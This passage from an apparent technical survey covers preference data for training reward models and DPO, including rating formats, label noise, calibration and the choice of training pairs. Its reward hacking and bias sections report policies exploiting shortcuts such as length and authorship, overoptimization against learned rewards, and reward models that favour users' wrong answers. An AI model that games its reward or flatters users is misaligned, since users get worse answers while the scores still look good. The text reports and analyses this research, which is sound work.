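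Forced choices affect the scale differently, by hiding ties. As with forced rankings, this does harm when raters break ties by a rule instead of at random. The guidelines for *HelpSteer2-Preference* told raters to pick the shorter response when two were otherwise equal. If raters follow that rule, they all vote for the shorter response in a tie, and a reward model that predicts those votes perfectly will overstate how much people care about length. Even if raters break ties at random, a 50% vote share could mean that nobody has a preference or that two groups strongly disagree.

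### Scores and choices from the same raters

Wang and colleagues had raters score two responses, then choose the better one and say whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The scores and preferences had a correlation of 0.90. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The researchers take this as evidence that choices capture finer distinctions than a five-point scale can.

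Some of that consistency may be an artifact. Suppose raters see no difference and call one response "slightly better" at random. Three raters will all agree 25% of the time. At least three will agree 62.5% of the time with four raters, and always with five. Most pairs had three to five raters, and keeping only the three most similar judgments would turn this chance agreement into apparent preferences. The rule about shorter answers could have added more such preferences.

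The trained models are better evidence that choices add information. The researchers trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the different kinds of judgment and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two responses.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Scores | 93.0 |
| Choices | 91.5 |
| Choices, weighted by stated strength | 92.7 |
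| Scores, then pairs derived from the scores | 92.9 |
| Scores, then choices weighted by strength | 93.7 |

Scores and choices did about equally well once the choices included how strong each preference was, and using both did best. Adding pairs derived from the scores didn't help, so the benefit of using both came from the choices themselves. But the differences are under a point, and the researchers used scores on this same benchmark to pick which saved version of each model to report.

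Training a policy directly with DPO produced a larger difference. Training on the raters' choices raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark with an AI judge, from 38.1% to 40.4%, while using pairs derived from scores lowered it to 32.6%.

Weighting by strength worsens calibration. The method multiplies the loss by 1, 2 or 3, as if stronger preferences had occurred more often. If 60% of raters find A much better and 40% find B slightly better, the weighted odds are 1.8 to 0.4. The reward model then learns a margin of 1.5, which corresponds to 82% of raters preferring A. That margin may be a better guide to how much people would gain from A, but it overstates the share of raters who prefer A, which is only 60%.

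### Learning the strength of a preference

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) also uses preference strength, but by ranking the comparisons from strongest preference to weakest, based on a signal such as how many raters agreed. The reward model then learns to reproduce this ranking under the Plackett–Luce model, with each comparison's margin in place of a response's reward. An extra item with a margin fixed at zero is ranked last, which pushes all the other margins above zero. If the list contains only one comparison, the method reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

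In a test on MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, ranking comparisons by rater agreement raised RewardBench 2 accuracy by 3.0 points over Bradley–Terry, averaged over 30 runs. It also matched Bradley–Terry's final accuracy with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement requires several labels per pair, so a developer who buys one label per pair would need more labels in total.

Cheaper signals didn't work as well. Using the strength raters stated gave 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. How quickly raters answered gave no useful information, perhaps because they also had to write justifications and answer other questions.

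Kaufmann and colleagues also propose measuring strength separately from order, by correlating the true and predicted sizes of the gaps between responses and ignoring which response is ahead. Multiplying every predicted reward by the same number leaves this correlation unchanged, so a model can have a perfect correlation and still be badly overconfident. The true gaps are unknown for real responses, so researchers can calculate the correlation exactly only in simulations.

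### Matching the split among raters

Halpern and colleagues train a weighted set of reward models to match how raters split between two responses. If 70% of people prefer A to B, models with 70% of the total weight should score A higher. They call this *pairwise calibration*. Their method trains one reward model on the observed vote shares, then trains each new model on the errors left by the existing ones and readjusts the weights.

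The experiments used ensembles of up to eight models on four datasets, one of which had model-based scores instead of human raters. Ensembles of only two to four models matched the vote shares better than the best possible single model that always sides with the majority. This is a weak baseline because it in effect predicts 100% for every winner. A single Bradley–Terry model can represent a 70% preference exactly, with a reward difference of about 0.85.

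The ensemble's advantage is that it can represent preferences that no single reward can. When three raters' majority preferences form a cycle, as in the earlier example, an ensemble with one model per rater reproduces every vote share. Developers can also train a separate policy on each model to keep minority views, which can be lost when a single policy is trained on one reward.

Matching how people choose within every pair still doesn't determine which response they would pick from a larger set. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and nobody puts B first. In a population where all six orders are equally common, every pair also splits evenly, but a third of people put B first. No number of pair choices can distinguish these populations, but asking people to pick the best of the three could. Thies and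 colleagues prove more generally that calibration on full rankings guarantees calibration on pairs and top picks, and that the reverse doesn't hold. This is a reason to show raters more than two responses at least some of the time.

### When raters don't notice a swapped choice

Calibration assumes that a recorded choice reflects a preference. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly people hold such preferences. Fifty online participants each chose the better response in 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. After some choices, participants saw the response they had selected on a new page and were asked to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the page showed the response they had rejected instead.

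Participants didn't object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer for its accuracy, although it called Lucifer a planet.

Participants didn't report 91% of the swaps, but this doesn't mean that 91% of preferences are arbitrary. In 34.5% of swaps, they gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they may have remembered it. In 21%, their reasons fitted the swapped response, and in 35.5% the reasons were too vague to fit either. The swap was also hard to spot because the page showed only one response, without a label. And because the swap came after the choice, the original label would still have been correct. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which is more direct evidence that labels are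 unstable.

AI judges had a different weakness. The 15 models Wu tested usually gave in when someone correctly stated their choice and urged them to reconsider, with a median rate of 91%. But when Wu calmly told them that they had chosen the other response, nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so 4% to 33% of the time.

### How much wrong labels matter

In a separate experiment, Wu randomly swapped a share of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on the result. An 86-million-parameter model's average margin halved when about 16% of labels were wrong, and a 2-billion-parameter model's halved at about 33%. The smaller model's accuracy on unaltered test labels fell only slightly, by 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%.

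The Bradley–Terry model predicts roughly this. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, the better response still wins most of its comparisons, so the order stays the same, but the margin shrinks. With unlimited data, a small margin would halve when 25% of labels are wrong, and a margin of 3 would halve at about 15%. A developer who tracks only accuracy could miss the smaller margins.

It also mattered which labels were wrong. Swapping the 30% with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the learned signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Wu argues that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns. That is true of correct labels, since a model learns little from a choice it already predicts confidently. But a wrong label on a clear pair should produce an even larger update, and a close pair's label is nearly random to begin with. The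 result is surprising enough to need replication, especially on larger models.

Wu also had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 responses. When half the labels were swapped, leaving no information about quality, the model trained on the original labels scored the picks no higher than random ones. The corrupted model's own scores for its picks still rose as the number of responses grew.

### How stable are people's choices?

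Asking the same people again gives a rough idea of how stable real labels are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days. Each comparison was between two responses to a participant's own question, and one response drew on personal information about them. Participants preferred the same response both times in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% when they had first rated one response much better and 59% when they had rated it slightly better, but the sample is so small that this gap could easily be due to chance.

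If someone has an 80% chance of choosing A each time, two independent choices will match 68% of the time, so a repeat rate of 68% doesn't mean that 32% of the labels were wrong. A margin of 1.39 accurately represents that 80% chance. The true chance may be higher, because participants could also call the responses about the same, and choosing that option the second time counted as a change.

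## Reward hacking: what the candidate set leaves undetermined

A preference label records only which response won, even if every rater would choose the same one. The reward model has to infer the reason from whatever the winning responses have in common. It can therefore reward any feature that usually accompanies winning in the candidate sets, including features the raters never cared about. Policy training then produces more of that feature, whether or not it improves the answers.

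### Learning length instead of quality

Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs, raters always choose the better response, and the better response is also the longer one in 90 of them. A reward that only counts words matches the raters' choices on 90% of the pairs. A reward that tracks quality imperfectly might match 85%, and a developer who compared the two on similar pairs would keep the word counter. Testing on pairs of equal length would reveal the problem. The word counter gives both responses in each pair the same score, so picking between them at random would match the raters 50% of the time, while the other reward should still match about 85%.

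Once a reward model has learned to reward length, it also gets a weaker training signal for quality, because a pair changes the model less when the model already predicts its outcome. At the start of training, each of the 100 pairs contributes a gradient of 0.5 toward quality, for a total of 50. After the model has learned that the longer response wins 90% of the time, 90 pairs contribute 0.1 each and the other ten contribute 0.9 each, for a total of 18, or 36% of the original. The table gives the same calculation for other datasets.

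| Pairs in which the better response is longer | Accuracy of a length-only reward | Gradient toward quality that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% |
| 90% | 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 4% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

If the better response is also the longer one in 90 of 100 pairs, a large network could still eventually learn to reward quality, because the better response is shorter in the other ten. If the better response is longer in every pair, nothing in the data separates quality from length, and the network will probably learn whichever is easier to detect.

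Features like length are associated with people's ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) examined the PRISM dataset, in which 1,396 people said how much seven attributes of a response mattered to them and then rated responses from 21 models. Among responses to the same prompt, length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey didn't ask about, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text-based measures of the seven attributes. This doesn't prove that people wanted longer answers, but Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that a model can learn a feature whether or not it caused the choice.

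### What more candidates do

Suppose raters rank four responses to each of the 100 prompts, and length correlates with quality as strongly as before. The rankings imply 600 pairs, and the longer response is better in about 540 of them. The word counter still scores 90%, and the developer has more evidence in its favor. Choosing pairs from a larger pool can worsen the problem if the judge favors longer responses.

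A designer can separate length from quality with a set of four candidates, made by writing a short and a long version of a good answer and of a poor one. Four of the six pairs compare good with poor. The good answer is longer in one of them, shorter in another and equally long in the other two, so length no longer predicts quality. The remaining two pairs compare versions of the same answer, so raters' choices there directly show what they think of length. It is better to have raters judge all six pairs or rank the whole set than pick only the best, which would split votes between the near-copies.

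Writing such versions takes care because rewriting can introduce new differences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) includes prompts for a language model to change one feature of an answer at a time. For vagueness, the model first rewrites an answer as a broad overview, then rewrites that overview to be specific, at roughly the same length. Because the model wrote both versions, its habits should appear in both.

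Developers can also check which features vary between responses before they pay for any labels. Movva and colleagues trained a small network to break the differences between paired responses into 32 features, and had a language model describe each one. They compared two datasets whose participants were given the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its responses independently from many models at high temperature, and the responses differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment prompted one model for four answers with diverse values, and those differed more in content, such as whether they raised environmental issues. Using many models thus produced a lot of the stylistic variation that a reward model can learn to reward in place of quality.

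Movva and colleagues applied the same method to LMArena, where the public votes between models' answers. They found that responses with Markdown formatting were 19 percentage points more likely to win at equal length, while refusals were 31 points less likely to win. Relabeling the harmful examples improved a reward model's safety results on RewardBench 2 by 37% without reducing its overall performance. More varied candidates wouldn't have solved this problem, because the voters did choose against refusals.

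### When a stronger model writes the chosen answers

The author of a response can be an even better shortcut than its length. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared seven sources of preference pairs for safety training. They trained six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using DPO on pairs for the same 10,000 prompts. They then gave the trained models harmful requests from the AdvBench test. GPT-4o scored 100 responses from each model for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a score of 5 counted as a successful attack. The table shows the average and range of the attack success rate across the six models.

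| Chosen response | Rejected response | Average attack success | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen response from the original dataset | Model's own | 57% | 31–69% |
| Larger model's | Model's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best from six similar-sized models | Worst from the same six | 28% | 3–45% |
| Original dataset's winner, labeled by people | Original dataset's loser | 26% | 4–41% |
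| Best from eleven models, including GPT-4o | Worst from the same eleven | 22% | 4–39% |
| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | 14% | 1–29% |

A reward model picked the best and worst responses in the three rows that mention them. The problem didn't show up in general ability. When the researchers built pairs from general prompts in the same ways, each model's average score on five standard benchmarks varied by at most two percentage points across these methods.

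In the third row, GPT-4o wrote every chosen response and the model being trained wrote every rejected one. Authorship therefore predicted the label in every pair, as length did in the last row of the earlier table. The model could satisfy the training objective by making GPT-4o's style more likely and its own less likely, without learning which requests to refuse. The training loss fits this explanation, since it dropped almost to zero within the first few steps on these pairs but declined slowly on pairs made from the model's own responses. Once the loss is that low, the model learns little more from the pairs.

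The researchers also trained a linear classifier, one of the simplest kinds, to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. On the GPT-4o pairs, its scores clustered near 1 for chosen responses and near 0 for rejected ones, with almost no overlap. The scores overlapped much more on the pairs from the model's own responses.

Across all the models and data sources, attack success was lowest when the pairs were moderately hard for the classifier to separate. Very easy pairs allow the model to rely on style, while very hard pairs may barely differ in safety or may have contradictory labels, so the model learns little from them. However, the classifier measures only how easy the pairs are to separate, and the feature that makes them easy to separate can be the one the model should learn. For example, clear refusals are easy to separate from detailed instructions for a crime.

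To find out which surface feature was responsible, Wang and colleagues altered the pairs in the first row of the table for a model with a 51% attack success rate. The rate became 49% when they matched the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses, 60% when they removed stray formatting, and 53% when they kept only pairs with equal relevance scores. With 100 test responses, none of these changes is clearly more than chance. Each alteration also removed only one clue to the author, and a model could have used the others.

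In the experiment's three worst rows, the researchers chose the winner by its source without checking which response was safer, so wrong labels could explain some of the failure. The three rows in which a reward model chose both responses are a fairer test of mixing sources. In those rows, attack success was 14% with the model's own responses and 22–28% with responses from several models, a much smaller gap.

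Even that gap depends on how one counts successful attacks. An alternative measure counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no standard refusal phrases. By that measure, the average success rate was 54% for pairs from the model's own responses and 36% for pairs from eleven models, which reverses their order. The three sources that chose winners by author were still the worst, at 77–86%, so the evidence against choosing winners by author is stronger than the evidence against mixing models.

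These findings all concern DPO for safety. The researchers found a similar pattern with harmful prompts from HH-RLHF, but they didn't train separate reward models on the pairs. Their results table also omits the models before DPO, so it doesn't show whether the bad pairs made the models less safe or only failed to make them safer.

### When raters take a shortcut

So far, the raters have mostly judged well, but the model has learned the wrong reasons for their judgments. Raters can also rely on a shortcut. Labelers preferred the summaries from Ziegler and colleagues' models to human-written ones, but those models copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles.

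Copying did make the summaries more accurate. The researchers found that 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries made only supported statements, compared with 6 of 30 on each for the original model. Labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none to penalize copying, and when the original model copied, it was accurate. The candidate sets probably contained few accurate paraphrases, so a reward for accuracy and a reward for copying would have favored the same summaries in most sets.

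But this can't explain why labelers also preferred plain copying to human writing. A program that copied the first three sentences beat the human-written summaries 97% of the time on Reddit posts and 89% on news articles. It also beat the trained model, 55% and 60% of the time. This fits Ziegler and colleagues' suspicion that some labelers mainly checked for copying.

Varying the candidates can show which of two features raters favor, but it can't make them favor the intended one. Adding human-written summaries to the candidate sets would have separated accuracy from copying, but these labelers would have ranked those summaries below the copies, and the reward model would have learned to reward copying with more confidence.

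Larger sets might encourage such quick checks, since careful comparison takes more work with each added summary while copied sentences stay easy to spot. The summarization data can't test this hypothesis because all the training comparisons used sets of four. In the final evaluations, labelers chose between two summaries and still favored copying, so the shortcut doesn't require a large set. A proper test would mix accurate paraphrases with copied sentences that miss the point, and check whether labelers choose the copies more often in larger sets.

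### When more reward makes answers worse

A shortcut does most of its damage once the policy starts to exploit it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurements of this. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, so they always knew the true, or "gold", reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of responses, then optimized against those smaller models. The gold reward rose and then fell while the learned reward kept rising, a pattern called overoptimization.

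For best-of-N sampling, the gold reward followed a simple curve,

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The gold reward peaks at d = a/2b. At twice that distance, the answers are no better than those of the starting policy.

More comparisons gave a higher gold reward and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Four times as much new data helped substantially, but repeating the same data four times didn't help.

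Random errors in the reward can't easily explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting a response whose learned reward is 2 points higher then gains 1 point of true reward on average. The other point is noise, but the average true reward never goes down. For it to fall, the errors have to grow as the policy moves away from the responses the raters judged.

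Gao and colleagues use length to illustrate two ways this can go wrong. In the first, the extrapolation problem from the earlier example, answers stop improving beyond the lengths in the training data. In the second, informative answers tend to be both longer and better, but a policy that selects for length produces longer answers without the extra information. Comparing padded and concise versions of the same answer would expose the second error, but it would expose the first only if some versions were longer than anything in the original data.

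DPO has the same problem, although it trains no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. A correction for length didn't fix this and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much extra data helps by repeating the experiment with up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward that best-of-N sampling could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. With more comparisons, the policy can also move further from its starting point before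 overoptimization begins, but in their theory that distance grows slowly.

These results cover the amount of data but not its variety. Aouad and colleagues increased the number of prompts, but always used 300 pairs per prompt and drew every response from one model. Their theory also assumes that each response's quality is independent of the others', so it can't account for a shared feature such as length. Gao and colleagues also used only pairs, so neither study's curves show what would happen if raters saw more than two responses at once.

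One remedy uses several reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds. They optimized either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Both methods eliminated overoptimization in best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 responses, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With PPO, preventing overoptimization also required a small penalty for drifting from the initial model.

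Models trained from different seeds tend to disagree about responses that the data barely constrain, so disagreement is a useful warning. But because all five models are trained on the same candidate sets, they can also share the same error. If longer answers nearly always won, all five may learn to reward length, and then they will all give a padded answer a high score.

### Biases in recent reward models

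Reward models still have many of these biases, and attempts to remove them can overcorrect. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each paired with a concise correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length and a padded correct answer. An older model preferred padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had chosen training data to avoid a preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

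All five models also penalized expressions of uncertainty. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". They were also sycophantic. On questions they could otherwise answer correctly, they favored the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

Each model's rewards also correlated with how closely a response resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but some reached 0.2 to 0.4. Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models learn this from preference data in which a few model families wrote many of the responses. If so, the pattern is a milder version of the authorship shortcut in the safety experiments.

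Some of these biases are easy to reduce after training. The researchers removed the part of each model's internal representation that tracked length, as they had done for position. This almost eliminated the link between length and reward among answers to the same mathematics problem. Yet the accuracy of the answers that the reward models ranked highest out of 64 rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The same technique worked for uncertainty but not for sycophancy, where it also made the models less likely to favor agreement with users who were right.

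Other shortcuts are harder to anticipate. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Balancing the data for length and formatting would not have prevented this.

### Do varied candidates reduce overoptimization?

The closest evidence comes from *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025), which varied the candidates used to test reward models but not the training data. The researchers had each of 14 existing reward models pick the best of up to 1,024 answers to mathematics problems, and measured how far its reward diverged from the actual accuracy of its picks. They then built 16 kinds of test set and checked which ones predicted that divergence. The table shows results for seven of them with one of the two policies.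 An r² of 1 means the test perfectly predicts the differences between reward models, and 0 means it doesn't predict them at all.

| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | r² |
|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from a version of GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from the same GPT-4 | 0.18 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one GPT-4o answer in different styles | 0.21 |
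| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | 0.82 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from random models | 0.92 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from random models | 0.94 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | 0.94 |

The first test fails partly because human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens and model-written ones averaged 407, so a reward model could do well or badly on it just by scoring shorter or longer solutions higher. Three restyled copies of one wrong answer were far less useful than a single wrong answer from a random model, so extra candidates helped only when they differed in more than style.

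Part of the benefit of larger sets comes from the scoring method. In the tests with several wrong answers, a reward model got credit only if it ranked the correct answer above all the wrong ones. When Kim and colleagues instead averaged the nine comparisons, r² was 0.85, hardly better than with one wrong answer. The strict rule resembles best-of-N sampling, where a single overrated wrong answer is enough to make the final output wrong.

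*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also found that reward models with similar accuracy can overoptimize to different degrees. For a test set of fixed size, it recommends using more responses per prompt rather than more prompts. Neither result shows that training on more responses per prompt would make a reward model harder to exploit, although it would be sensible to try.

*DCRM* (2025) selected DPO training pairs from eight responses per prompt instead of five. The trained model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 22.4% to 23.4%, and its average response became slightly shorter, so the larger pool didn't lead to longer answers. But the change in pool size was small, every response came from the same model, and a final win rate can't show whether overoptimization would start sooner or later with the larger pool.

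## How the candidate set changes the trained model

Policy training depends on the size of the reward margins between responses as well as on how the rewards rank them, so a reward model that ranks responses more accurately can still train a worse policy. In DPO, the choice of rejected responses can also affect the policy in ways that an accuracy score doesn't measure.

### Why accuracy isn't enough

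Suppose a policy writes answers A, B and C equally often, and A is the best and C the worst. One reward model scores them 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, which is the right order. Another scores them 1, 0 and 0.5, which wrongly puts C above B. Reinforcement learning pushes an answer up in proportion to its probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward. The push toward A is 1/3 × 0.01 with the first model and 50 times as strong, 1/3 × 0.5, with the second. Rescaling both rewards to the same range won't help if very bad answers that the policy almost never writes take up most of the first model's range.

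In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement. The bound is proportional to the reward variance (the spread of rewards over the policy's own responses) to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by eight doubles the bound. The result holds however accurate the reward model is.

The researchers tested this with reward models that differed only in where their training pairs came from. Some pairs came from the policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the rest were pairs of UltraFeedback responses from other models. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the true reward. The last row shows a version of the true reward that they flattened without changing how it ranks responses.

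| Share of prompts with the policy's own pairs | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened true reward | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback responses but inaccurate on the policy's own responses trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. A developer who tested these reward models only on UltraFeedback responses would still rank the third row above the first. The flattened true reward also improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. One learned reward worked better than the true reward for the first few epochs, but with longer training, learned rewards stopped improving the policy sooner than the true reward did and could make it worse.

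After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy, and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The negative correlation is not a general finding, because it comes from a handful of rewards, one of which the researchers built to have high accuracy but low variance. In best-of-N sampling, only accuracy matters, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

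Accuracy predicted policy quality poorly in other experiments too. In *R-Align* (2026), the correlation between reward models' accuracy on HelpSteer3 and the quality of the policies they trained was 0.37, but all the models scored between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range would weaken almost any correlation. The correlation was 0.95 for a measure that also checked the reasons the reward models gave. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that accuracy counts every wrong ordering equally, although some do no harm to policy training. Versions of accuracy that weighted errors by their harm usually predicted policy quality better, but sometimes still poorly.

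### What DPO does with a pair

Reinforcement learning scores the policy's new answers throughout training, while DPO trains only on the recorded responses, even after the policy starts producing different ones.

The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses change relative to each other. Suppose each response starts at 1%, and training lowers the chosen one to 0.8% and the rejected one to 0.1%. The loss falls because the chosen response is now eight times as likely as the rejected one. But both have become less likely, and the 1.1 percentage points they lost have moved to responses that nobody judged. In reinforcement learning, the policy would start to produce those responses and the reward model would score them, accurately or not.

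Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out which policy minimizes the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions p₊ and p₋:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Pukdee and colleagues showed that a separate reward model would learn the logarithm of the same ratio. With unlimited data and perfect training, the two methods would therefore produce the same policy. In practice they differ because the data cover few of the possible responses, and only reinforcement learning keeps testing new ones.

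A scorer that picks answers well may still build poor DPO pairs. Best-of-N sampling uses only the top response, while a DPO pair also needs a rejected one. Two scorers that always choose the same top response but reject different ones would give users identical answers but build different training sets. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) treats picking answers and building pairs as separate objectives, and proves that two selection rules give nearly the same DPO loss and gradient if they select nearly the same pairs.

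### When more samples make DPO worse

People usually build DPO pairs by scoring several responses with a reward model and pairing the best with the worst. *Finding the Sweet Spot* tested whether this method works better with more samples. Xiao, Ye and colleagues used four starting models: fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and the instruction-tuned releases of both. They sampled between 5 and 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and scored them with ArmoRM. They evaluated the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, mainly by length-controlled win rate.

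Adding more samples soon stopped helping. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the win rate was 31.9% with two samples, 45.2% with five and 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60. An extra run with 400 samples gave 42.0%. The fine-tuned Llama's results fluctuated without a steady gain, and the results for both Mistral models eventually declined.

To find better pairs, the researchers calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores for each prompt. They picked the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and those closest to μ, μ ± σ and μ ± 2σ, then trained a policy on each of the 21 possible pairings. For most models, the best pairing was μ + 2σ against μ − 2σ. With 200 samples, it gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points above the usual method with five samples. Pairing two high-scoring responses, μ + 2σ and μ + σ, gave 34.63%, which was still above the model's 23.75%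 before this training.

The table shows the same model's win rates with 400 samples.

| Rejected response | Highest score chosen | μ + 2σ chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% | – |

The researchers call a rejected response at μ − 2σ crucial, but in the table, any rejected response from μ − 2σ up to the mean worked fairly well. The very worst response and near-ties with the chosen response did not. With 805 test questions, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the differences among the three middle rows are small relative to the noise.

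It is less clear why the worst response does so badly. If scores are normally distributed, the response nearest μ − 2σ is about the fifth worst of 200, so a small change in rank lowered performance by about 5 points. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, since pairs of extremes gave the lowest training loss but not the best policy. They also argue that a very wide gap in reward saturates the loss and leaves little to learn. That argument is incomplete, because the DPO loss doesn't contain the scorer's rewards. Its margin starts at zero for every pair and grows only as the policy changes. The worst of hundreds of responses may have some odd feature that the policy easily learns to avoid, similar to the shortcuts that reward models learn, but the experiments don't test this.

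The proposed remedy is to choose the best of all the samples and reject the worst of five drawn at random. With this method, all four models improved as the number of samples rose from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. With a second reward model, Skywork, performance rose similarly and then plateaued. The researchers describe the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ. Under a normal distribution it averages only μ − 1.16σ, but the table suggests that a response at that level works nearly as well.

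A developer would have to generate 80 times as many responses to gain less than one percentage point. With 400 samples, choosing the highest-scoring response and rejecting one that scored two standard deviations below the mean (μ − 2σ) gave 49.1%, while an earlier team had reported 48.2% for ordinary DPO with five samples.

### Does the chosen response matter more?

Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen response matters much more than the rejected one. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and gave each prompt five responses from several sources, which a Skywork reward model sorted from best to worst. On UltraFeedback prompts, when they kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one, the length-controlled win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%. When they instead kept the worst response as the rejected one and improved the chosen one, the win rate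 rose from 25.8% to 36.5%. The pattern was the same on a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, where the win rate ranged from 19.2% to 20.9% when the rejected response varied and from 15.2% to 20.9% when the chosen one did.

Improving the chosen response in a pair also widens its score gap over the rejected one, so the team measured the two effects separately. Raising the chosen responses' average score by 2 to 3 points while keeping the gap about the same added 7 to 9 points to the win rate. Keeping the chosen responses identical and widening the gap by 1.6 to 3.2 points added only 0.8 to 1.4 points to the win rate.

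One of their theorems helps explain this. Suppose the chosen responses are fixed and each rejected response is a fresh sample from the current policy. Early in training, DPO gives every pair about the same weight, so the average push from the rejected responses is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = 0$$

The other pushes cancel because the probabilities always add up to 1. This leaves the push toward the chosen responses, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and a penalty for drifting from the reference model. In a test on UltraFeedback, this form of DPO reached 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone.

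The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that higher-quality chosen responses help, at least up to about μ + 2σ, and that many different rejected responses work about equally well once the gap between chosen and rejected is wide enough. Pan and colleagues used the worst of five responses, and with five responses the usual method still worked well for Xiao and colleagues.

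The two studies' results differ at the extremes. In one, rejecting the worst of 400 responses instead of one at μ − 2σ lowered performance by 7 points, and rejecting a response that scored almost as high as the chosen one lowered it by about 20. In Pan and colleagues' study, rejecting the second-best response lowered performance by only 3 points. Their responses came from several models, so even the top two may have differed clearly, while two high-scoring samples from one policy may be almost the same answer.

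Another of Pan and colleagues' results complicates their conclusion, because it suggests that the source of a rejected response can matter even when its score doesn't. When they mixed in 10% of data whose rejected responses came from the model being trained, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, although the average score of the chosen responses didn't change. That gain is larger than any they got by changing the quality of the rejected responses.

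### Wrong answers from smaller models

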